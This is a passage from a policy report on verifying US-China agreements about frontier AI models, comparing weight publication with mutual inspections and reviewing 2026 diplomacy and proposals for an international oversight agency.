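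All of this depends on a complete register, but smuggled chips and chips from an undeclared factory would not be on it. Inspectors would also struggle to find a small group of machines that runs a finished model. A team of military hackers could run a model on the same 35 chips that could hold it for inspection, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sensors and personnel checks would probably miss something so small. Violations will need fewer machines as chips and training methods improve, so Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could block a capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to give societies time to prepare defences.

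### Publishing a model compared with admitting inspectors

As of 2026, several Chinese companies have published their models' weights, which has let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the models without asking permission. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. The United States could offset this imbalance by letting Chinese inspectors examine an American model under controlled conditions.

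| | One state publishes the weights | The other state admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state under inspection | It permanently gives its rival the model | It pays for guards and equipment, and risks leaks |
| Cost to the inspecting state | Computers and staff to run the tests | The same, plus travel and the risk of exposing its test questions |
| Reciprocity | The publisher cannot withdraw the model if it gets nothing in return | Either side can stop inspections if the other does |
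| What third countries receive | The model itself | At most, an agreed verdict |
| What stays hidden | Undisclosed models, secret uses and usually the training data | Undisclosed models and secret uses; the training too, unless the inspection covers it |

Inspection is better suited to bargaining because the two sides can exchange visits one at a time. Publication requires no negotiation and protects the inspecting state's secrets, since that state can test the model at home. Tang Jie, founder of the developer of the GLM models, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. His company benefits from that view, and publication would not reassure Washington about models that China's military keeps to itself.

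Third countries gain much more from publication. The inspectors' verdict might still help them, because American and Chinese officials have good reason to expose each other's failures. If both agreed that a model had passed, the finding would be more convincing than either government's word about its own company. But if both governments wanted to use a model's ability, they might both have reason to conceal it.

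### Diplomacy in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued a matching statement. After a second summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

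The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

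In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further, saying the two countries expect to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would let American and Chinese officials compare their methods, but not test each other's models. Neither his reported remarks nor the terms announced in September mention access to weights.

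On September 21, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 leaders as its first signatories. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks". It does not mention weights or define "sufficient", so query access might be enough for one model and far too little for another. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. It therefore lacks the endorsement of the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

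IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The two countries could start by jointly inspecting a model whose weights are already public, which would test the inspection room, equipment and rules without putting any secrets at risk.

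### Proposals for an international agency

The Call also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach dangerous thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) had argued that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight.

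Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. Coe and Vaynman's theory covers only the leaks, which could make an agreement impossible if they helped a rival enough. Giving up the lead is a separate political obstacle, though a government might accept the loss if it feared an AI catastrophe enough.

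An international agency would have its own inspectors and could share its findings with countries that have no leading developers. But the United States and China may prefer to inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Each could then choose and supervise its own inspectors and keep its findings from other countries. An agency would involve staff from many more states, and hackers and spies have targeted similar bodies.

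The two arrangements could work together if the agency never handled weights. American and Chinese teams could inspect each other's models in jointly guarded rooms, while the agency's staff checked the seals, watched the random choices and confirmed that the published result matched the sheet that left the room. The agency could then tell third countries whether the inspectors had followed the agreed procedure, though those countries would still depend on the two rivals for the tests themselves.
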